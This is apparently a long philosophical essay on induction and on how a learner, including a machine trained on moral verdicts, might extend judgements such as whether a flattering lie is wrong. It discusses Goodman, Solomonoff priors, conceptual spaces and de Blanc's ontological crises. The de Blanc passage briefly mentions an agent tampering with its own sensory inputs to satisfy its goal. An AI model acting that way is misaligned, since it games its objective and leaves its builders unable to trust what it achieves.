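Miller found the same effect in 1974 while studying how close a false theory is to the truth. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Two forecasters wrongly predict cold.

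| Forecast | Errors about "hot", "rainy", "windy" | Errors about "hot", "Minnesotan", "Arizonan" |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

The first forecast is nearer the truth in one language and the second is nearer in the other, though both languages can describe the same weather. Miller concluded that a sound comparison should give the same result when the forecasts are translated. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, rejects this requirement and accepts that closeness to the truth is relative to a set of concepts. That removes the contradiction between the two rankings, but a learner would still have to decide which set of concepts to use.

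### The ugly duckling theorem

A learner might try to avoid choosing among predicates by counting every predicate the language can define. With four cells there are sixteen predicates, one for each set of cells. "Is a lie" covers two cells, "is a lie or harmful" covers three, and one predicate covers all four, so it applies to everything.

Take any two different cells. A predicate that applies to both must include those two, and may include or leave out each of the other two, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 predicates. So the guest's lie shares exactly four predicates with each kind of act:

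- With a harmful lie it shares "is a lie", "is a lie or harmful", "is a lie or harmless" and the predicate that applies to everything.
- With a harmless act that isn't a lie it shares "is harmless", "is a lie or harmless", "is not both a lie and harmful" and the predicate that applies to everything.

A harmful act without a lie differs from the guest's act on both original predicates, but the two acts still share four predicates, including "is not paired". Replacing "harmful" with "paired" doesn't change the count, because the sixteen predicates stay the same.

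The result holds for languages of any size. With k yes-or-no features, there are 2^k possible combinations and 2^(2^k) definable predicates (37steps, a pattern-recognition website). Any two different combinations share a quarter of the predicates, so with three features they share 64 of 256. The theorem is named for its consequence that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other, provided the description distinguishes all three. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the theorem and Goodman's grue as examples of a single kind of relativity and proved a general theorem that covers both.

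In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson calls the conclusion absurd and looks for the assumption responsible. One option is to question how the theorem deals with infinity. Another is to hold that only some predicates stand for real properties, so that sharing "is a lie or harmless" doesn't make two acts alike. A learner could also keep all sixteen predicates and give some more weight than others. In a finite language such as the one in the moral example, the learner has to restrict or weight the predicates, and needs a reason for choosing one restriction or weighting over another.

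### Quine's innate similarity

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine argued that people are born giving more weight to some similarities than to others. Before infants know any words, some things already seem more alike to them than others, and without this innate sense of similarity nobody could learn a word from examples. A child who hears "yellow" applied to a banana and a lemon has to judge what else is yellow by how similar other things look.

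Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, explains how Quine applied similarity to grue. Any two green emeralds resemble each other in colour, but two grue ones may not, since one could be green and the other blue. For Quine, the projectible predicates are those that apply to kinds, which are groups of similar things. He regarded kind and similarity as nearly the same notion and never found a satisfactory definition of either in logical terms.

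Natural selection is the reason to trust an innate sense of similarity. Creatures that are "inveterately wrong in their inductions", Quine wrote, tend to die before they reproduce. A learner can therefore take its ancestors' survival as some evidence that its sense of similarity is good, and can also check whether its own predictions succeed. Science can correct this sense too. Dolphins look like fish, but zoologists class them with mammals, and Quine thought that a science relies less on how similar things seem as it matures.

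One objection is that selection favours survival, and some mistakes can help an organism survive. In Scholz's example, a hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses very little, while one who mistakes a bear for a boulder may be killed. Evolution may therefore have left people too ready to see living things where there are none.

A more serious difficulty is that natural selection has acted only on past cases. Creatures who sorted things into grue and bleen, with t still in the future, would have eaten the same fruit and fled from the same snakes as our ancestors. Their survival would have supported "grue" as strongly as our ancestors' survival supports "green". Quine's account explains why people agree about similarity, but it justifies their predictions only for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past in the terms people use, such as "green".

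A shared sense of similarity may be more useful for learning moral verdicts than for learning about emeralds. There is little reason to think that evolution made people good at telling whether flattery is wrong. But if the learner's task is to predict the judges' verdicts, and the judges share an innate sense of which acts are alike, a learner with the same sense has an advantage. A human learner probably has it already, but a machine does not inherit one, so its sense of similarity has to come from its design and training.

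### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis thought the world should determine how much each property counts toward similarity. In a 1983 paper he accepted that every set of things, however mixed, has a property that all and only its members share. These abundant properties can't explain resemblance, since any two things share countless of them. He therefore singled out a small minority as natural. Sharing a natural property makes things genuinely alike, and the laws of nature concern these properties.

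Naturalness comes in degrees. The perfectly natural properties are roughly those of fundamental physics, and the longer the definition another property needs in terms of them, the less natural it is. "Green" is far from perfectly natural, but more natural than "grue". How natural a property is does not depend on anyone's mind. Lewis explicitly rejected a "psychologistic theory of naturalness", on which some properties are natural because people happen to think in terms of them.

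A distinction between natural and unnatural properties would give the learner a reason to prefer "green" that a speaker of the grue language would also have to accept. Goodman denied that the learner could have such a reason. To find out whether its predicates were natural, the learner would check how simply the best scientific theory could define them. But as Titelbaum objects, the learner would already need a list of natural properties to work out which theory its evidence supported best.

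Scholz argues that some realism of this kind is still worth having, because scientists have sent rockets to Mars and developed a vaccine against polio, which would be hard to explain if their concepts did not match real divisions in nature. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it will persuade only people who already trust such inferences. It gives them a fair reason to think that physicists and biologists have found some natural properties, but it gives no similar support to predicates without a record of successful prediction.

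Nobody could write out definitions of "is a lie" and "is harmful" in terms of particles and fields, let alone compare their lengths. Even if "is harmful" turned out to have the shorter definition, the learner would still need a reason to think that wrongness follows the more natural property, since the judges might simply care about honesty. Lewis's account was meant to explain objective resemblance and the laws of nature, and a moral rule need not resemble a law of nature.

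### Gärdenfors's convex regions

In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors argued that induction is a problem of how to represent knowledge, and that computer programs that represent knowledge in sentences will face much the same difficulties as Carnap's generation did.

*Three Levels of Inductive Inference* (Gärdenfors, 1992) illustrates how the choice of predicates shapes induction with a program design from a 1987 textbook. The program has to find the rule that a hidden set of playing cards obeys. The programmer gives it a list of permitted predicates, such as "numbered", "face", "black" and "red", and leaves out others, such as "bent" and "played with the left hand". The program then discards every rule that conflicts with the examples. Gärdenfors observed that much of the inductive work is done before the program starts, because the programmer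 has already chosen the predicates.

Gärdenfors proposed representing things as points in a conceptual space, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, pitch, weight and time. Distance in the space stands for dissimilarity. A region is convex if every point between two of its points also lies in the region, as in a disc but not in a ring. Under his criterion, only properties that correspond to convex regions may be used in inductive inferences. He considered convexity necessary but allowed that it might not be sufficient.

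This can be applied to emeralds on a plane whose axes are time of first examination and hue. "Green" is a band that runs the whole length of the time axis, so it is convex. "Grue" is the green band up to t and the blue band afterwards. A straight line from an early green point to a much later blue one passes through green points just after t, which are not grue. "Grue" is therefore not convex, and the criterion excludes it.

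Some evidence that people's concepts are convex comes from speech. A vowel's identity depends largely on two frequencies, its first and second formants. In a 1961 study, Fairbanks and Grubb recorded American speakers and plotted their vowels by these frequencies. The examples of each vowel that speakers approved and listeners could identify formed a convex region. People had used the vowels long before phoneticians discovered the two dimensions, so the result gives some support to the choice of dimensions as well as to convexity.

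Täljedal argues in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility* that Gärdenfors applies his convexity criterion inconsistently to "grue" and that the criterion excludes too much. Dispositional predicates, such as "soluble" and "fragile", typically lack convex regions, but people project them with good reason. Hernández-Conde finds in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions.

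Gärdenfors himself raised the deeper difficulty of how to choose between competing spaces, which he called the "metaproblem" of induction. If a learner's space had a grue–bleen dimension in place of hue, "grue" would form a single band and "green" would split in two at t. Convexity would then exclude "green", so the criterion can sort predicates only after something else has fixed the dimensions.

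According to Gärdenfors, dimensions have several sources. Some, such as colour and pitch, are probably innate. Children learn others, as when they learn to distinguish the volume of a liquid from its height in the glass. Scientists add more, as Newton did by separating mass from weight. A learner could judge its space by how well it coheres with the rest of its knowledge and how well it works in practice. Gärdenfors, like Quine, relied on evolution to keep innate spaces roughly in line with the world. Scholz concludes that this justifies people's inferences only by their past success, which Goodman had already appealed to.

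When the dimensions are given, convexity can narrow the choice of rules in the moral example but not settle it. If one axis measures how deceptive an act is and the other how much harm it does, "is a lie" and "is harmful" each cover half the plane, so both are convex. "Paired" covers two opposite quarters and "a lie or harmful" covers three quarters, so neither is convex. Convexity therefore excludes the rule that an act is wrong if it is either a lie or harmful, which is one of the four that fit the verdicts. It still allows the two rules that disagree about the guest.

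The convexity criterion also leaves open the scale of each axis. If the first coordinate measures deception and the second measures harm, the typical wrong act might be at (1, 1), the typical acceptable act at (0, 0) and the guest's lie at (1, 0). The lie is then one unit from each typical act. If the learner doubles the scale for deception, the lie is two units from the acceptable act but still one from the wrong act, so it is classified as wrong. If the learner doubles the scale for harm instead, the lie is classified as acceptable. Convex regions stay convex when an axis is stretched, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer one scale over another.

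The learner also couldn't test its space the way the phoneticians could test theirs, by checking whether familiar categories are convex. Every act in the series was either a harmful lie or a harmless act that wasn't a lie, and many spaces would put those two groups into separate convex regions.

The learner could, however, ask people which acts seem alike. Cognitive scientists often build conceptual spaces this way, adjusting the distances to fit people's similarity judgements, and some researchers have proposed using such spaces to measure how closely a machine's values match human ones. With enough similarity judgements, the learner could set the scales for deception and harm without any verdicts on harmless lies. This assumes that people who find two acts similar will also judge them alike, and that the people it asks see the guest's lie much as the judges do.

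## How people extend value judgements to new cases

People often judge acts unlike any they have judged before, and most could decide quickly about the guest's lie. To imitate them, a learner has to know how they do this. It also needs a way to tell when a judgement about a new case is mistaken, which is harder for "wrong" than for "green".

### Whether observation can correct a value judgement

People who disagree about whether emeralds are green or grue can settle the question by examining one dug up after t. But people may still disagree about whether the guest did wrong even after they find out, and agree on, whether the cook was pleased, what the guest intended and whether anyone was worse off a year later.

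In a series of posts in 2026, Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), argued that a predictive model's errors show which concepts to change or drop. An AI might even stop using the concept "human" and predict everything from atoms. Values can't be tested this way, because definitions and training examples capture them only imperfectly and no experiment supplies what they miss. An AI that dropped "human" from its values could make a terrible mistake without making a single false prediction. So in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) treats extending values to new situations as vital to alignment.

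How far the argument applies depends on the learner's task. If the learner is predicting what the judges will say about the guest, the judges' answer shows whether the prediction was right, just as looking at the emerald does. If the learner is deciding whether to tell such lies, the judges' answer helps only if the learner already has reason to trust them.

The argument is also compatible with the existence of moral truths. The philosopher John McDowell holds that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and that this sensitivity provides knowledge. On this view there may well be a fact about the guest. But anyone checking one person's sensitivity has to use their own or somebody else's, whereas a spectrometer gives the same reading whatever colour its user expects. The argument is therefore safest when limited to the claim that every test of a value judgement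 relies on some other value judgement.

### Later verdicts, outcomes and reflection

People often correct their moral views, sometimes because they learn new facts. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe someone who hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person judges it right after learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again after learning that it also caused many more deaths. The verdict changes twice, but the person's view of how much lives and promises matter stays the same.

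People also learn from how their decisions turn out. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments with 2,328 participants in total, reported in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. (One everyday example in the paper of such a conflict is whether to tell a friend the truth about their bad cooking.) Participants saw the consequences of each choice before the next dilemma. For roughly half of them, chosen at random, the cost–benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly. For the others it was the reverse.

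In the first experiment, the share of participants choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 51.8 per cent on the first dilemma to 68.2 per cent on the last when that option worked, and fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent when following the rule worked. Many participants seemed to learn about the two strategies in general, and what they learned carried over to real donations.

Experience can therefore change how people extend their values. But in the theory that Maier and colleagues tested, people learn from their own evaluations of past decisions. Participants could already tell good outcomes from bad ones, and they learned which strategy led to more good ones. The experimenters could also teach participants to rely more on rules or more on consequences by choosing the outcomes, so the shift does not show that either group had come closer to the right balance between the two.

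Reflection can also change the standard itself. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, discusses how quickly Americans' attitudes to gay people changed. They changed across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so younger people replacing older ones explains little of the shift. May thinks a larger factor was that people learned that a child or friend they loved was gay, and could not consistently respect that person's relationship while rejecting others like it.

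This is a correction by the standards of the people who made it. But they could also have been consistent by rejecting their own child's relationship, as some parents did. The outcome depended on which of the two judgements they were less willing to give up, as in Goodman's mutual adjustment of rules and inferences.

### The size principle

Psychologists can study how people extend a rule by inventing one and showing participants a few violations of it. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. They proposed that people reach fine moral distinctions by sound statistical inference, using a principle that also helps to explain how people learn words. They used the approach to challenge explanations based on emotion or an innate moral grammar.

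May illustrates the size principle with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one and rolls it twelve times, and every result is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these results, but it would be quite a coincidence if the ten-sided one had. If a hypothesis covers m equally likely cases, and someone draws n examples at random from them, the probability of getting those examples is

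(1/m)^n

The twelve rolls are therefore (10/6)^12, or about 459, times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one. If the friend had one die of each size, the probability that she picked the six-sided one is now about 83 per cent.

For the moral example, suppose the learner believes that a typical hundred acts include ten harmful lies, ten harmless lies and twenty harmful acts that involve no lie. The rule "wrong if both" then covers ten acts, "lies are wrong" covers twenty, "harmful acts are wrong" covers thirty and "wrong if either" covers forty. The learner starts out equally confident in these four rules. A teacher then picks wrong acts at random as examples, and all of them are harmful lies.

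| Wrong acts shown | "Wrong if both" | "Lies are wrong" | "Harmful acts are wrong" | "Wrong if either" | Probability that the guest's lie is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the teacher also picks ten acceptable acts at random, and none is a lie or harmful, the wider rules become more probable, but the last probability rises only to about 0.003. The learner is still almost certain that the guest did nothing wrong.

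Earlier, a learner with equal confidence in the same four rules stayed at 1/2 however many verdicts it heard, because its examples were chosen differently. It saw acts that came up for some reason other than being wrong, then heard verdicts that all four rules predicted equally well. Here the teacher picks acts because they are wrong, so the absence of harmless lies is evidence that such lies are not wrong. Parents do something similar when they correct a child. But if the judges hear only cases that someone complains about, and nobody complains about harmless lies, the learner can infer nothing from their absence.

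The principle also needs a set of hypotheses to choose from. The narrowest one that fits is "only the acts shown so far are wrong", which would be preferred to every other hypothesis and make all new acts acceptable. A learner avoids this only by giving such hypotheses a very low prior, or by having no predicate that covers exactly the acts shown.

### Acts and outcomes

Many moral rules are act-based, meaning that they forbid people to do something without requiring them to stop others from doing it. Someone who keeps their own promises has obeyed an act-based rule about promises, even if they let a neighbour break one. A consequence-based rule also forbids people to allow the outcome, in this case a broken promise.

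*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 research inferred an act-based rule from one example. They saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, and concluded that the rule did not forbid merely allowing it. The size principle favours this conclusion, because the cases of causing an outcome are a subset of the cases of causing or allowing it. But if the narrower rule covers half as many cases, one example favours it by a factor of only two. If people are much more confident than this factor warrants, they probably expected an act-based rule from the start.

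Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation, though it might instead be innate. On their account, it is an overhypothesis, Goodman's term for a hypothesis about what other hypotheses are like. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will expect the same of a new bag, and can guess the colour of the rest after seeing one marble. Similarly, a child who has learned many act-based rules may expect the next rule to be act-based.

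They tested whether experience with some rules changes what people infer about others:

- In the first study, participants learned three rules of one kind, either act-based or consequence-based, before a new one. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule forbade allowing the outcome.
- The second study compared participants who had seen one consequence-based rule with participants who had seen three. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule was consequence-based.
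- In the third, participants read examples of laws that punish either intentional acts or accidents. Those who had read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents as well.

These results show that a few examples can shift the bias. They fit the view that children learn the bias, but adults could also adjust an innate expectation in this way. May adds that in recorded conversations, adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do, so children have the evidence they would need to learn the bias.

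Partington, Nichols and Kushnir studied a different aspect of scope, namely which groups of people a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults and 120 children sample violations of unfamiliar rules. Learners could use ordinary statistical inference, without any tribal instinct, to conclude that a rule applied to only one group, although they tended to expect rules to apply widely. The size principle alone would not produce that expectation, so their prior again influenced what they inferred.

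The bias for act-based rules only slightly supports "lies are wrong" over "harmful acts are wrong", even though lying is an act and harm is a result. The experiments compared causing an outcome with allowing the same outcome, and either moral rule can take either form. An act-based rule about harm forbids people from causing harm themselves, which the guest did not do.

Children also get evidence about cases like the guest's that the judges' learner lacks. May suggests that they gradually notice that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one hurts them little. People may also work out exceptions as new cases arise. Levine and colleagues (2024) propose that people imagine the affected parties negotiating over whether to allow a breach of the rule. On this account, the lie is permissible if the cook would have agreed to a little flattery. The learner must therefore know what the cook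 cares about, which does not follow from any list of past verdicts.

### Whether wrong acts have anything in common

These experiments assume that participants can describe the new rule in terms they already have. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could describe the rule for applying "wrong", "cruel" or "kind" without using evaluative words. They call the evaluative "shapeless", meaning that the things an evaluative word applies to need not have anything in common that can be stated in non-evaluative terms.

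The idea goes back to a 1981 paper in which McDowell pointed out that all the acts a word like "kind" covers might have nothing else in common, so that only someone who understood the word could see why they belong together. He still accepted supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an illustration from Margaret Little. People can be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of somebody who is easily hurt, or forgetting to put a friend on a guest list. A doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not cruel, and Little thinks that only the concept of cruelty can explain this grouping.

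In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) defends the thesis by imagining an outsider who watches people use an evaluative concept without engaging with the evaluations behind it. If the concept matched some non-evaluative category, the outsider could learn to apply it correctly just by noticing that category. Roberts finds this implausible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains why supervenience does not settle the dispute between the two views. Supervenience guarantees some true generalisations that link moral words to non-moral descriptions, such as a list describing every possible wrong act in full detail. But both sides agree that such a list would not be a moral principle, because it would be enormously long, include irrelevant details and explain nothing.

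Jackson, Pettit and Smith replied that the acts a moral word applies to must have a real pattern at the natural level, because people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They allow that the pattern may be complicated, and that it may be a disjunction, so that each act has at least one of several features. But they argue that if wrong acts had nothing in common at the natural level, it would be incredible that people apply the word "wrong" to them so consistently. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out this argument and objects to it.

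Tsu replies that people can use a word competently without knowing anything that all its instances share. They may compare new cases with typical ones, which would explain why they recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds. They may also rely on rules of thumb with exceptions, such as "birds fly". And people consistently call two quite different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, "jade".

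The argument from learnability seems right that there is a pattern in how a person uses "wrong", since the person's brain is finite and something in it leads from descriptions of acts to verdicts. But the pattern may depend on the person's own reactions. Acts that shock people might have nothing else in common. Tsu attributes a view of this kind to McDowell, for whom competence with a moral word comes from sharing a way of life with the people who use it.

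If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a learner with no evaluative concepts could in principle find the pattern behind "wrong" from enough examples. It would still face Goodman's problem, since many patterns fit the same examples and only one is right. If the evaluative is instead shapeless, the learner could match every past verdict and still misjudge new cases, however long it studied the acts. It would do better to study the people who judge the acts and learn what they care about. The running example may itself rely on an evaluative concept that the learner lacks, because to harm someone is to make them worse off, and "worse" is evaluative.

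Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness is special to values. He found no direct argument for the shapelessness thesis, only claims that it may be true for all we know. The same difficulty seems to arise for "painful", and perhaps for "red" and "horse", which nobody has managed to define in independent terms either. If he is right, shapelessness may make "wrong" hard to learn, but it doesn't distinguish projecting "wrong" from projecting "green".

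### Which extension the judges meant

A learner might try to avoid these difficulties by asking what the judges meant by "wrong" all along. Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus" shows why this is hard to answer. Dorst describes someone who tries to answer the puzzle by saying that by "adding" they meant putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But they have counted only a finite number of heaps, so a sceptic can ask whether by "count" they meant a procedure that gives a different result for large heaps.

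Judges who say that by "wrong" they meant "disrespectful" face the same question, since they have never applied "disrespectful" to a harmless lie. Telling a learner to go on in the same way does not help, because learners can claim to be doing that whether they condemn or excuse the guest.

Kripke's puzzle applies equally to "green", but it seldom causes trouble in practice because people apply "green" to new cases in nearly the same way. They agree less about "wrong", and some judges may never have had anything in mind that covered the guest. Their answer would then be a new decision, and a learner who predicted it correctly would not have uncovered what they had meant by "wrong".

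### When the language changes

So far, the learner's language has stayed fixed as new cases arrived. If the language changes, even the old values may no longer have a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists, and its utility function assigns each state in that model a number for how good it is. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as it previously understood them.

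To resolve the crisis, De Blanc looks for a function φ that translates each state of the agent's new model into states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the value of a new state x is U(φ(x)). If φ gives several old states with different probabilities, the value is the average of U over those states, weighted by probability. Defining the agent's goal by its sensory inputs would also avoid the crisis, because the inputs do not change with its model. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on its inputs may tamper with them.

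To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the other direction and requires each model to simulate the other as closely as possible. The agent should be able to translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back and get roughly what the original model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensory inputs. Only the structure of the models matters, so renaming their states has no effect.

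He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A computer search for the best translations, repeated ten times from random starting points, gave the result below. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, to show what happens when the old goal has no obvious counterpart.

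| Location in the new corridor | Translation into the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. For the other goal, the method gives the new middle location half the value of location 2. That may be a reasonable compromise, but exploring the corridor further could not show whether it is correct. The agent adopted the new model because it predicts better, but its predictions don't determine how to translate the goal.

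de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also preserves whatever the old predicates left out. Suppose a learner has only the predicate "is a lie", disvalues lies, and then learns to distinguish harmful lies from harmless ones. The natural translation sends both new kinds back to "lie", so both keep the old disvalue and the learner condemns the guest. A learner who started with only "is harmful" would excuse the guest by the same procedure. Each has carried its values over faithfully, including the choice of predicate that made them disagree.

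De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. The definition of death is one example. For most of history, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working soon lost their heartbeat too, so nobody needed to decide which loss made someone dead. Ventilators then made it possible to keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors could measure both functions precisely, but they couldn't work out from the measurements which one people had cared about when they valued being alive. After a long argument about what people value in being alive, many countries adopted a definition of death that includes brain death, though some families and religious communities still reject it.

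## Simplicity and counting arguments about learned goals

Someone who trains a machine on human verdicts would like to know beforehand how it will extend them to new cases, but usually can't tell from its internal features. Two arguments offer a prediction that doesn't require looking inside the machine. According to the simplicity argument, the machine will acquire the simplest goal that fits its training. According to the counting argument, it will acquire a goal of whichever kind is most numerous. For a machine trained on moral verdicts, the possible goals include judging by "lies are wrong" and judging by "harmful acts are wrong".

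### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours simple hypotheses and covers every pattern a computer could produce. The learner first writes its observations as a string of 0s and 1s, for example with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable". It then needs a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, where a program is also a string of bits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the weight of an observed string x on a machine U as

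λ_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p))

over the programs p that make U print a string beginning with x. Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and the sum leaves out any program that merely lengthens another one in it.

The number 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next digit, the learner compares the weight of x followed by 1 with the weight of x followed by 0.

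A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose that the shortest program for "lies are wrong" is 100 bits long, that the shortest for "harmful acts are wrong" is 103 bits long, and that we can ignore all other hypotheses. Both hypotheses fit every verdict, but the first gets eight times the weight of the second because its program is three bits shorter. The probability that the guest's harmless lie is wrong is therefore 8/9.

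### What a difference of twenty bits can do

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. In Neth's Python examples, a program that prints endless 0s takes two lines, and one that prints ten 0s followed by endless 1s takes six. On a machine with different basic operations, which Neth calls "gruesome" after Goodman's predicate "grue", the second string has the shorter program. After seeing ten 0s, learners who use these two machines may expect different digits next.

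The invariance theorem limits how far machines can disagree. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of x on each machine. The reason is that V can run an interpreter, a program that makes it imitate U. Anyone can turn a program for U into one for V by putting the interpreter in front of it, which adds the same number of bits to every program. A second interpreter does the same in the other direction, and the longer of the two sets an upper limit on c.

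Suppose c is only 20 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters. For each rule, the values for the machines in this table differ by at most 20 bits.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of "lies are wrong" | 100 bits | 100 bits | 120 bits |
| Length of "harmful acts are wrong" | 100 bits | 120 bits | 100 bits |
| Relative weight of the two rules | 1 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
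| Probability that the guest's lie is wrong | 0.5 | about 0.999999 | about 0.000001 |

Switching from machine A to machine B changes the relative weight by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Switching from B to C changes it by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion, because one rule gets shorter while the other gets longer. Real interpreters are much longer than 20 bits, so the theorem permits larger shifts than these, though it doesn't imply that they occur between machines people would use.

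### When evidence removes the difference

In Bayesian learning, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If one hypothesis predicts every verdict with certainty and its rival gives each a probability of 1/2, twenty verdicts make up for a 20-bit disadvantage in prior probability. A single error eliminates a hypothesis that makes definite predictions, so one verdict on a harmless lie would eliminate one of the two moral rules on all three machines.

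Defenders of Solomonoff's prior appeal to a general theorem from 1962 by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Each machine's prior gives some probability to everything that another machine's prior allows, so the theorem implies that learners using different machines' priors will almost surely come to agree as they observe more of the same sequence. Neth adds that their predictions approach the best possible ones if a computable process generates the data.

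Seeing more harmful lies and harmless truths would not bring the learners with machines B and C closer to agreeing about the guest, because both rules predict the verdicts on those acts equally well. This is compatible with the convergence theorem, which concerns the learners' predictions about the sequence they are observing. If that sequence never includes a harmless lie, they will come to agree that the next act is almost certainly not one, but they can still disagree completely about the verdict on one. They could therefore give different answers if a user later asked about the soup.

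### A prior that nobody can compute

No algorithm can calculate Solomonoff's prior, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. The usual reply is that we can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply undermines the appeal to convergence.

The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, the construction builds a sequence of 0s and 1s that starts with 0. Each later digit is 1 if the prior, given the digits so far, assigns 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. A computer can produce this sequence, yet the prior never assigns any digit after the first a probability above one half, so it assigns the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. If the prior treats every digit as a fair coin toss, the sequence is all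 0s, which is as regular as a sequence can be.

Every computable approximation therefore excludes some computable pattern. If two approximations exclude different patterns, the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of two learners using such approximations must then give some probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. Requiring all approximations to exclude the same patterns would restore agreement, but it would mean assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff wanted to avoid.

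A defender can therefore have guaranteed convergence or a usable method, but not both. This argument seems sound, but it shows only that usable methods aren't guaranteed to converge. Two sensible approximations might still agree about most of the data people collect.

Tom Sterkenburg has questioned whether Solomonoff's approach supports a preference for simplicity. The argument for such a preference is that Solomonoff's predictors favour simple patterns and provably approach the truth, so favouring simple patterns leads to the truth. In a 2016 paper, Sterkenburg restated the predictors in Bayesian terms and found that they succeed because they give some weight to every hypothesis of a certain computable kind. The supposed preference for simplicity amounts to an assumption that the data come from a source of that kind. Sterkenburg's more recent chapter, *Solomonoff induction*, concludes that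 the attempt to define a universal predictor fails because of a generalised version of Putnam's argument. It is also critical of the claim that the approach gives machine learning an ideal to aim for.

### Averaging over every possibility

A learner could avoid favouring simple patterns by treating all patterns alike. But in the 1990s David Wolpert proved, in what he called no-free-lunch theorems, that all methods of prediction then do equally well on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If the histories are equally probable, every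 method is wrong half the time on average, even one that always expects the opposite of what happened the day before.

The eight histories are the state-descriptions of a language with the single predicate "tasty". Carnap rejected the measure that gives them equal weight because it prevents learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object on the same grounds to reading the theorem as proof that all methods are equally good, since a uniform distribution over histories amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that any method which takes only data as input must have an inductive bias. Many standard methods take a set of hypotheses from the user as well as data, and theorists can prove that such a method does well relative to that set.

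Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), includes a formula for a method's performance that does not assume a uniform distribution. The formula is an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with an entry for every possible pattern. In effect, a method does well to the extent that the patterns it expects are the ones that occur.

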